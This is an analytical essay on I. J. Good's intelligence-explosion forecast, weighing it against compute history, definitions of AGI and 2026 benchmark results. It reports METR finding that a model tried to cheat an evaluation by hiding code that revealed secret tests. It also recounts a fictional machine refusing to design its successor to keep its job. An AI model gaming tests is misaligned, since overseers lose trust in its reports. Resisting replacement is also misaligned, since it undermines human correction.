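When Good finished the paper in 1964, the fastest computer in the world was the new Control Data 6600, which could do about three million arithmetic operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4. The 6600 would have needed about 210 billion years to do that many. Epoch estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used more than ten times as many operations as GPT-4's.

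Good knew that the computers of 1964 were too small, so it is fairer to use the computers available at his deadline. The fastest machine at the end of 2000, IBM's ASCI White, performed about five trillion operations a second and would have taken nearly 130,000 years to train GPT-4. To finish in a hundred days, it would have had to be about 460,000 times faster. This comparison slightly understates ASCI White's speed, because its rating is for more precise arithmetic than training needs. But even with training methods that required a thousandth of the computation, it would have needed over a century.

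Between the 6600 and ASCI White, the speed of the fastest computer doubled about every 21 months. At that rate, the fastest computer would have been able to train GPT-4 in a hundred days by about 2033. Companies got there about ten years sooner because they spent more money and connected thousands of chips of a kind first designed for video games.

On the route AI has taken, the shortage of computing alone was enough to rule out an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Other routes might not have needed so much. A person can become a great scientist on far less reading than a language model gets, and a cleverer design might need much less computing. Good's trade between design and size allowed for that.

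Most AI researchers would object that Good's machine also lacked a training method and enough text, not only hardware. In 1965 nobody had a practical way to train a network with many layers. Backpropagation became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986, and the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, dates from 2017. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on about 300 billion words and word fragments, while Good's ten million statements, at ten words each, come to 100 million words. No collection of machine-readable text close to the size of GPT-3's existed until people had spent years filling the web. Even if Good had had a modern data centre in 1965, his forecast would not have come true by the following year, and probably not within the next decade.

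But researchers lacked methods partly because they lacked machines, since they could not find out what very large networks do until they could run some. A note to Good's 1962 essay reports a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments with artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks had too few components, much as a small model of a bridge can mislead an engineer about the full-sized one. He seems to have been right. Small networks gave disappointing results for decades, which discouraged people from working on the methods that later succeeded with big ones. So the blame can't be divided into separate percentages for hardware and methods.

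A shortage of hardware is a much weaker explanation for the lack of an ultraintelligent machine since about 2020. Some AI companies now run clusters of 100,000 or more chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s has about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. That is 800 times the number of components that Good thought might be enough for a carelessly designed machine. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because an artificial neuron or synapse takes many transistors, and he offered his number only as an example. But if it was anywhere near right, we already have enough components for an ultraintelligent machine and lack either the design or the education.

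## Surpassing people at every intellectual activity

A machine could be extraordinary and still fail Good's definition, which is stricter than any term people now commonly use for advanced AI. Good asked for a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Write M(a) for how well the machine does activity a, and H<sub>p</sub>(a) for how well person p does it. The definition then requires that

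M(a) ≫ H<sub>p</sub>(a) for every activity a and every person p

where ≫ means "is far greater than". The machine must therefore leave the best mathematician behind at mathematics and the best novelist behind at novels. No human being has come close to this, since nobody is the best in the world at more than a few things.

### All, far and any man

The word "all" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, and taken literally it gives silly results. A machine that outdid every living scientist and artist would fail if a few people could still guess their relatives' thoughts slightly better. The definition leaves out physical skills such as mending a pipe. It is less clear whether tact or a sense of humour counts as an intellectual activity, and Good gave no list.

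"Far" is difficult to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which an extra unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. Chess is one of the few exceptions, because its rating system converts a gap of d points into the weaker player's expected score per game:

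E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>)

The best chess programs are very roughly 800 Elo points stronger than the best human players. The gap is approximate because people and programs mostly earn their ratings in separate pools of games. An 800-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/101 per game, so a world champion could expect about one point from a hundred games against such a program, probably as two draws. That surely counts as "far" surpassing people, as Good's definition requires, but nobody has a comparable scale for philosophy or poetry.

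By writing "any man", Good compares the machine with individuals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher standard, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". A machine could be a better physicist than any living physicist and still produce less physics than all of them together, so it could meet Good's standard without meeting theirs.

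The closest later term to Good's is "superintelligence", which the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". He counted wisdom, social skills and creativity in science among those fields. This definition allows a few weaknesses, while Good's "all" allows none. But Bostrom explicitly included social skills, which Good may not have had in mind.

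Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard than Good's. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require a machine to match people over a wide range of tasks, as do most uses of "human-level AI". The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it by the work a system can do.

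| Term | Standard of comparison | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | The best person at each activity | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Result of an intelligence explosion (Muehlhauser and Salamon) | Humanity as a whole | Capabilities in general | Far |
| AGI (ARC Prize) | People as learners | Any skill a human can acquire | None, equal efficiency is enough |
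| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Must outperform, by any amount |
| Human-level AI (common usage) | An ordinary or skilled person | Most or all mental tasks | None |

### Three hard cases

A chess program easily meets two of Good's conditions, because it far surpasses its human opponents, however clever they are. But it can do nothing else, so it fails the condition that the machine surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, and it would fail every other definition in the table too. Good would readily have rejected it, because computers were already playing draughts in 1962 and he did not regard them as intelligent for it.

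A system could match experts at most desk work but fail at odd, easy tasks. In late November 2026 Google released a test of this weakness, described in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It has 544 elementary questions covering 20 basic abilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The test measures whether a model gets such questions right every time, even when they are changed slightly. Such a system might pass OpenAI's definition of AGI, since tasks like listing the colours of letters are not paid work. It fails Good's definition on two counts, because it is worse than a child at the easy questions and only equal to experts at desk work.

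The third case is a system that equals a large research organisation, but only by running thousands of copies of itself. Good anticipated this in 1962. He thought machines would communicate so much faster than human committees that they could act as one, and he considered the number of machines "a matter of definition" if they were linked closely enough. Bostrom also allowed a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation.

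On either view, the difficulty is that copies help much more with some activities than with others. Suppose one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and 500 copies try it independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.993

If an organisation of copies produces 500 answers, each with a 1% chance of being right, it has almost solved the problem as long as a computer can check them. If there is no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, it still has only a 1% chance of picking a right one at random. Copying therefore turns a weak mathematician into a strong one more easily than it turns a mediocre novelist into a great one. Such an organisation might be far better than any person at proofs and programs, but no better than people at judgement.

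### A trigger much broader than the loop

Good's intelligence explosion requires only one of these activities, designing machines. A machine that was superb at design and poor at everything else could therefore start the explosion before anyone built the ultraintelligent machine that Good thought would cause it.

Good probably didn't notice the mismatch because he thought of intelligence as one quality that comes in different amounts. In his 1962 essay, the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. In this view, a machine at a high level of intelligence would be good at everything that machines at lower levels could do.

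The same passage contains evidence against the ladder. Good remarked that his lizard would be "totally unable to play draughts", while computers that could play draughts were far from matching a lizard. So computers were already gaining abilities in the wrong order in 1962, and that continued. They beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, years before any computer could hold a decent conversation. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to give computers adult performance at draughts or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

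Language models partly revived Good's assumption. A single model can now translate, program, explain law and prove theorems, and successive models have improved at most of these together. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. But models are still better at some activities than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematical version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Models look far more uneven when compared with people, because people have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

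Good's view has some merit here. Designing AI systems may not be a narrow skill, because it involves choosing what to try, judging ambiguous results and noticing when a measurement is misleading. If so, a machine would need broad ability to take over the whole job, though it would not need anything close to superiority at everything.

### Where the scores stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had come furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and the hardest, in Tier 4, are comparable to research problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a corrected edition of Tier 4, which corresponds to solving 42 of the 43 problems in Epoch's corrected set. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

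| Test | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | OpenAI's figure |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | Maximum reasoning effort, $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% | High reasoning effort, $18,817 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | About $24,200 |
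| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 100% | About $4,100 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 72.6% | OpenAI's simulation, about 40 minutes a task |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that passes the task to a model and stores its notes. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces ARC Prize's November results, which show that the gap between the two harnesses had narrowed only a little.

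Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap as a reason to discount the higher figure. OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that its staff were puzzled that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old open problem in graph theory, did badly at these games. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The Standard harness is the better choice for a fair contest between companies, but the higher figure counts for Good's question because he was asking about a machine, and a machine's memory is part of it.

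Even a score of 100% doesn't get a system very far towards Good's standard, though, because human testers can solve all of the games. ARC Prize did find that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that it took 51.7% fewer per level on average. Good, however, compared the machine with the cleverest person.

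The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam also have known answers, so at least one person can answer each of them. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions and tried to make them as hard as possible. The best models answered fewer than one in ten correctly when the test came out in January 2025, and that November Google reported 37.5% for its Gemini 3 Pro. Only problems that nobody has solved can show a machine surpassing everyone, and some problems in mathematics now have.

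Progress in using ordinary computer programs is slower. On OSWorld 2.0, which sets tasks on a computer desktop, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed about 75 minutes a task. Reliability is also a weakness. In November, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would be right about 91% of the time on any one attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), which would not be outstanding for a human analyst.

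### Time horizons and their ceiling

The most quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and running models on the same tasks. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, or about eight doublings in three years.

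METR warned in May 2026 that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few tasks that long. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one trial submission, the model hid code that revealed the secret tests. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

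METR published a new collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, summarises the result. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and says it is doubling every 3.6 months.

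Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. Rewarding good taste in research questions is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

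AI systems also appear to handle shorter tasks inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled testers who were new to each job. An expert who knows the job might do it up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside the company. Even that would leave a gap of three or four times, which probably reflects vague instructions and messy work that no benchmark includes.

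The same agents are also much better at some jobs than at others. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, all six fell short of the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

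### Whether GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but did not officially call the model AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". He expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

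Astra's breadth is the best argument for Good's forecast. One system saturated a test of research mathematics and a test of learning unfamiliar games, and also works as a programmer and an office assistant. Analysts at the research firm Forrester called it an early form of "competent AGI" because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, they also conceded that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision.

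ARC Prize itself disagreed with the strongest reading of its test. Its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and it stated that a near-perfect score on them does not prove AGI. The AGI Society, a researchers' association, concluded from its review that the published evidence did not yet support the claim. It rightly separated the abilities for which it found no comparable test from those that Astra demonstrably lacks. OpenAI's own definition also went untested at first. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on an internal successor to that test, but a gain over an older model does not show whether either one outperforms people.

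Much of this quarrel is about what a word means, as Brockman acknowledged when he said that definitions differ. The factual disagreement is narrower. People who think Astra qualifies emphasize how quickly it learns a new game. Those who disagree emphasize whether it retains what it has learned and whether it can be left to do a job unsupervised. On the second point, the evidence from METR, Epoch and OpenAI's own staff is against Astra.

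Even the most generous verdict on Astra, that it is an AGI, falls far short of Good's definition. As of late November 2026, clearly no system meets it. The best models far surpass people in speed and breadth of knowledge, and in parts of mathematics they have solved problems that everyone had failed to solve. But a single exception is enough to rule a system out, and models still do worse than people at weighing philosophical arguments and designing useful experiments. No single machine has all the best scores either, although Good's own terms would allow several to be connected.

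### The forecast Good made in case he was wrong

In 1962, Good predicted that if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, machines would still transform research and trading but would compose without much inspiration. Most of this came true in the decade after 2016. Neural networks made machine translation good enough for everyday use, and chatbots became a common way to look things up. In research, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, which earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Trading is a weaker match, since computers had taken over much of the trading in shares before 2016. Music services can now turn a sentence into a finished song in about a minute, and any chatbot can write a poem in seconds.

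"Uninspired" is harder to score, because Good specified the standards of gifted people, and ordinary readers are easier to please. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that non-experts could not tell a chatbot's poems from those of famous poets and liked the chatbot's better. Demanding users are less impressed. Every, a media and software company that tests new models on its own work, called GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing" and found that it could not vary its default designs or be creative, thezvi reports. OpenAI says the model's prose is more direct and has less filler than before. Good's adjective still seems right for the poetry, although the evidence is mostly a matter of taste.

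Good's fallback forecast, in which machines have only "a modicum of intelligence", was wrong about mathematics, because AI systems were settling open problems by 2026. In November thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned a claimed computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude. If it holds up, it would be by far the most famous example. Good had expected a ceiling to apply to both the sciences and the arts. In that case, he wrote, the main hope for explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women", who might then remove the ceiling. Nobody has tried to breed such people, and the progress in mathematics came without them.

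Good's fallback forecast fits the language models of about 2023 better than those of late 2026. Like his main forecast, it treats machine intelligence as a single level across all subjects, but the systems people have built exceed its limit in mathematics and still fall short of it in poetry.

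## The argument that machines would design better machines

Good's argument for the intelligence explosion takes up two sentences of the 1965 paper and is easy to check. Its steps are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
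4. Each of those machines can design better ones in turn.
5. So machine ability explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is the definition, step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 does not follow, because a machine that designs better than any human might still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers fills the gap by adding the premise that people built the first such machine. If it designs better than they do, it can design a better machine than any they could. It is itself a machine that people designed, so it can design one better than itself.

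This repair has a weak point, because Good compared the machine with individuals, and in practice thousands of people would have built it. A machine that designs better than each of them might still not design better than all of them working together. Running many copies would probably solve the problem, but step 4 would then depend on how many copies someone could afford to run.

### What the definition leaves out

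Even if every machine can design a better one, an explosion doesn't follow, because each improvement could be as small as a thousandth of one per cent. Good's definition requires the machine to far surpass people, but it doesn't specify how much better its successor must be.

The definition also doesn't require the improvement to be fast. Machines that took thirty years to design each new generation would fit steps 1 to 4 but fall well short of Good's own standard for "explosive". The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers had described the scenario too weakly to be interesting, partly because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, so ordinary trends would reach any level eventually. Chalmers answered that this ignores the time limit. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, far less than the gap he had in mind.

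Somebody also has to set the machine to designing better ones, and Good considered only whether the machine would be willing. His 1965 paper mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, which was also his 1962 answer to the problem of a selfish machine. But he expected the machine to change "out of all recognition", and a machine that feared replacement might not welcome that either. He did not discuss owners who have more profitable uses for the machine, or governments that forbid the work. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters", and they include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He claims only that an explosion will come if none of them occurs, whereas Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow.

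A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, although it has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Whether Good's argument succeeds therefore depends on how much a better designer improves the design, which the form of the argument can't settle.

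### From human level to ultraintelligence

Good's trigger is so demanding that he needed a reason to think people would ever meet it. His reason was that the last stretch would be cheap. In 1962 he had claimed that a machine with the gifts of a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than one with the gifts of an ordinary baby.

This argument has some merit. As far as anyone knows, Newton's brain used about as much material and energy as other people's, and took no more to grow. But Good also held a mistaken belief that made the argument look stronger. In 1959 he wrote that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex as a person, which would mean that a few extra neurons explain the difference in intelligence. By modern counts, people have about 16 billion and chimpanzees less than half that. That is still a modest increase for such a large difference in intelligence,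 but it is much bigger than Good thought.

But a builder with cheap materials still has to know how to arrange them. People like Newton are born by chance, perhaps once in many millions of births. If builders also had to rely on chance, making many slightly different machines and keeping the best, the search would cost millions of times as much as one machine. Unlike parents, though, they could copy a lucky result, so they would pay for the search only once.

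Good expressed his own doubts in a note, suggesting that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people in general are not more intelligent. Good preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy. Machines would escape both limits, so these explanations suited his forecast, but he had no evidence about how well very large artificial brains would organise themselves.

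B. V. Bowden's objection that it is easier to make human brains in the usual way is about price. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which discussed Bostrom's later book on the subject, distinguishes a machine that can do a person's work at any price from one that can do it for what a person costs. Bowden denied that the second kind would come, and for the 1960s he was right. Good's central estimate for a machine with a great scientist's gifts was $500 million, enough to raise and educate thousands of people. Good admitted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomic.

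Bowden overlooked that machines can be copied. Every human brain needs about twenty years of teaching, but an engineer can load everything one machine has learned into another like it within hours, so Bowden's objection weakens as people run more copies.

Good replied that doubling the cost would probably produce ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation, and it is not obvious what the extra money would buy. Two machines would be like two colleagues, and a machine twice as fast would finish the same work in half the time. Neither would far surpass the cleverest person, so his claim depends on a machine twice the size having much greater abilities.

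Chess offers a rough test. As a rule of thumb, doubling a chess program's speed has gained it about 60 Elo points, enough to score about 58.5% against its slower self. Going from equality with the world champion to the present lead of roughly 800 points through speed alone would take more than 13 doublings, or about a 10,000-fold increase. Language models don't support the figure either. OpenAI used more than sixty times as much computing to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, and although GPT-4 was much better, it did not far surpass the cleverest people. Bostrom also noted in 1998 that extra money buys only a modest short-term gain in computing power. While the computing that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, a builder who doubles the budget gets only what a rival could get for the original budget by waiting a year and a half.

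Good's claim holds up better if it is about time instead of money. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a specially built supercomputer. In 2006 a program on an ordinary PC beat the reigning champion, because chips had become cheaper and programmers had found better methods. So chess machines did not stay at human level for long. But they had taken thirty years to get from the level of an ordinary tournament amateur, which an MIT program reached in 1967, to that of the champion, and this is the stretch that corresponds to going from any baby to a baby Newton.

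### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

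1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument is conditional on no defeater intervening. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers committed himself to much less than Good did by giving a date. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

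For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to imitate its workings closely, and that such an imitation would be intelligent. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, because anyone who asks the question must live where it evolved, even if it evolves almost nowhere in the universe. Chalmers agreed in 2012 that the argument from evolution should be secondary.

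The second premise serves the same purpose as Good's double-the-cost claim but doesn't include a cost estimate. It assumes that people will reach AI by an "extendible method", one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software isn't either, because making the copy more exact doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, so if one of them reaches human level, this premise looks fairly safe.

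The third premise is Good's explosion, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He labels the first AI+ as AI<sub>1</sub> and its designer as AI<sub>0</sub>, with AI<sub>1</sub> more intelligent by δ. The thesis is that an increase of δ in a designer's intelligence always yields an increase of at least δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. AI<sub>1</sub> can then design an AI<sub>2</sub> that exceeds it by at least δ, AI<sub>2</sub> can do the same, and enough steps lead to AI++.

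The size of the steps is crucial. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) summarised the premise as a simple induction, in which intelligence of degree n leads to degree n + 1 for any n. In that form it is easy to miss that the degrees must not shrink. Chalmers himself gave the example of a 10% gain that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these together gives

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

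so the line never gets more than about 21% beyond its starting point, however many generations there are. If every generation gains 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the start, which is the multiple Chalmers suggested as a possible threshold for AI++.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since each system must exceed the last by at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such systems will exist. Chalmers accepts this. He wrote in 2012 that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, that he had no knockdown argument, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated on the thesis.

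The result also depends on the scale. If a measure of intelligence doubles with every generation, its logarithm rises by equal steps, so the same history looks explosive on one graph and steady on the other. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit people's intuitive judgements of intelligence, but that isn't much of a constraint when almost no ability has an agreed scale.

He also offered a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs a capacity G whose increases come with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with more G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of reasoning. This improves on Good's argument because it doesn't require a machine to be good at everything. It also allows an explosion in some abilities but not others, which fits the uneven systems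 that people have built so far.

### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treated the same problem as one of investment. He asked how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better organised, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

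His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on a number k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting an atom. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Applied to machines, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. The total from a single unit is

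1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is below 1

If each improvement leads to another k times as large, the total improvement levels off at twice the original when k is 0.5 and at ten times the original when k is 0.9. The total grows without limit only if k is 1 or more.

The delay between rounds matters as much as k, and Good's argument includes no estimate of either. In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because a few of them appeared late. If they had all appeared at once, the same k would have doubled the number every tenth of a second.

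Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so a mind that spends w units of thought on itself gets back only log(w). With logarithms to base 2, a million units return about 20. Adding those 20 to the million and investing again returns about 20.00003 less a rounding error, so reinvestment achieves practically nothing.
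- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy already grows by reinvesting the results of human thought, and AI joins in as one contributor among billions. Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every few months.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** A machine improves its own software or gets hold of more computers, and each gain quickly pays for a larger one.

Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, as a machine could. The evolutionary evidence is indirect, however, because it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, not how hard it is for an engineer. Economic growth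 is no better as evidence for combustion, since human brains stayed the same throughout. Yudkowsky did not expect precise calculations, but he wanted each side to state its assumed returns as a curve that historical evidence could refute.

### Whether anyone would notice

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who took part in the same exchange with Chalmers, thought an intelligence explosion likely but asked what "explode" would mean if the observers sped up too. If every mind and machine in a society of software minds started to run a thousand times faster, the minds would live through a year in less than nine hours of outside time. But their speeds relative to one another would not change, so they might not see an explosion. People outside would probably be unable to follow most of what happened.

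Chalmers agreed that a perfectly even speed-up might be undetectable from the inside, but he thought a real one would be uneven. Some processes would keep their old pace, so the speed-up could be measured against them, and better algorithms would make a difference that speed alone would not. He conceded that being faster is hard to distinguish from being more intelligent, and he left the distinction partly to definition.

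Hutter's problem matters less for judging Good's forecast because Good expected machines to make giant strides every month in medicine and other sciences. People outside could count cures without keeping up with the machines' thoughts. The problem would matter more if the machines did not share their results.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of Good's argument, lists Chalmers, Bostrom, Solomonoff and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among its defenders, along with a sizeable minority of today's AI researchers. Chalmers counted about fifteen people among his 26 commentators who endorsed the idea or treated it sympathetically, and about seven outright sceptics, only three of whom engaged with the premises in detail.

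**Improvements get harder to find.** Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, and chip design, for instance, has needed more and more people to keep improving at the same pace. The best reply is that in Good's loop the machines doing the research improve too. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to move to new methods as old ones run out, which he compares to leaping between hills instead of climbing one. He also thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum possible intelligence.

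Even if it had, he adds, speed and numbers might be enough. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. For 300 geniuses that is 1,500 years of thought, so the being would have to think nearly 50 billion times as fast as one person, which assumes a great deal of hardware. His replies make it plausible that there is a lot of room above human ability, but they don't answer the objection, because they don't establish that each improvement makes the next one feasible.

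**Design needs experiments, chips and factories.** Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time that a factory needs to make a chip. Let s be the share of a design cycle that thinking cannot shorten, and let N be the factor by which machines speed up the rest. The whole cycle then becomes faster by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If waiting takes up a quarter of the cycle, machines that think a thousand times faster would complete the cycle just under four times faster, and even faster thinking could not raise that above four.

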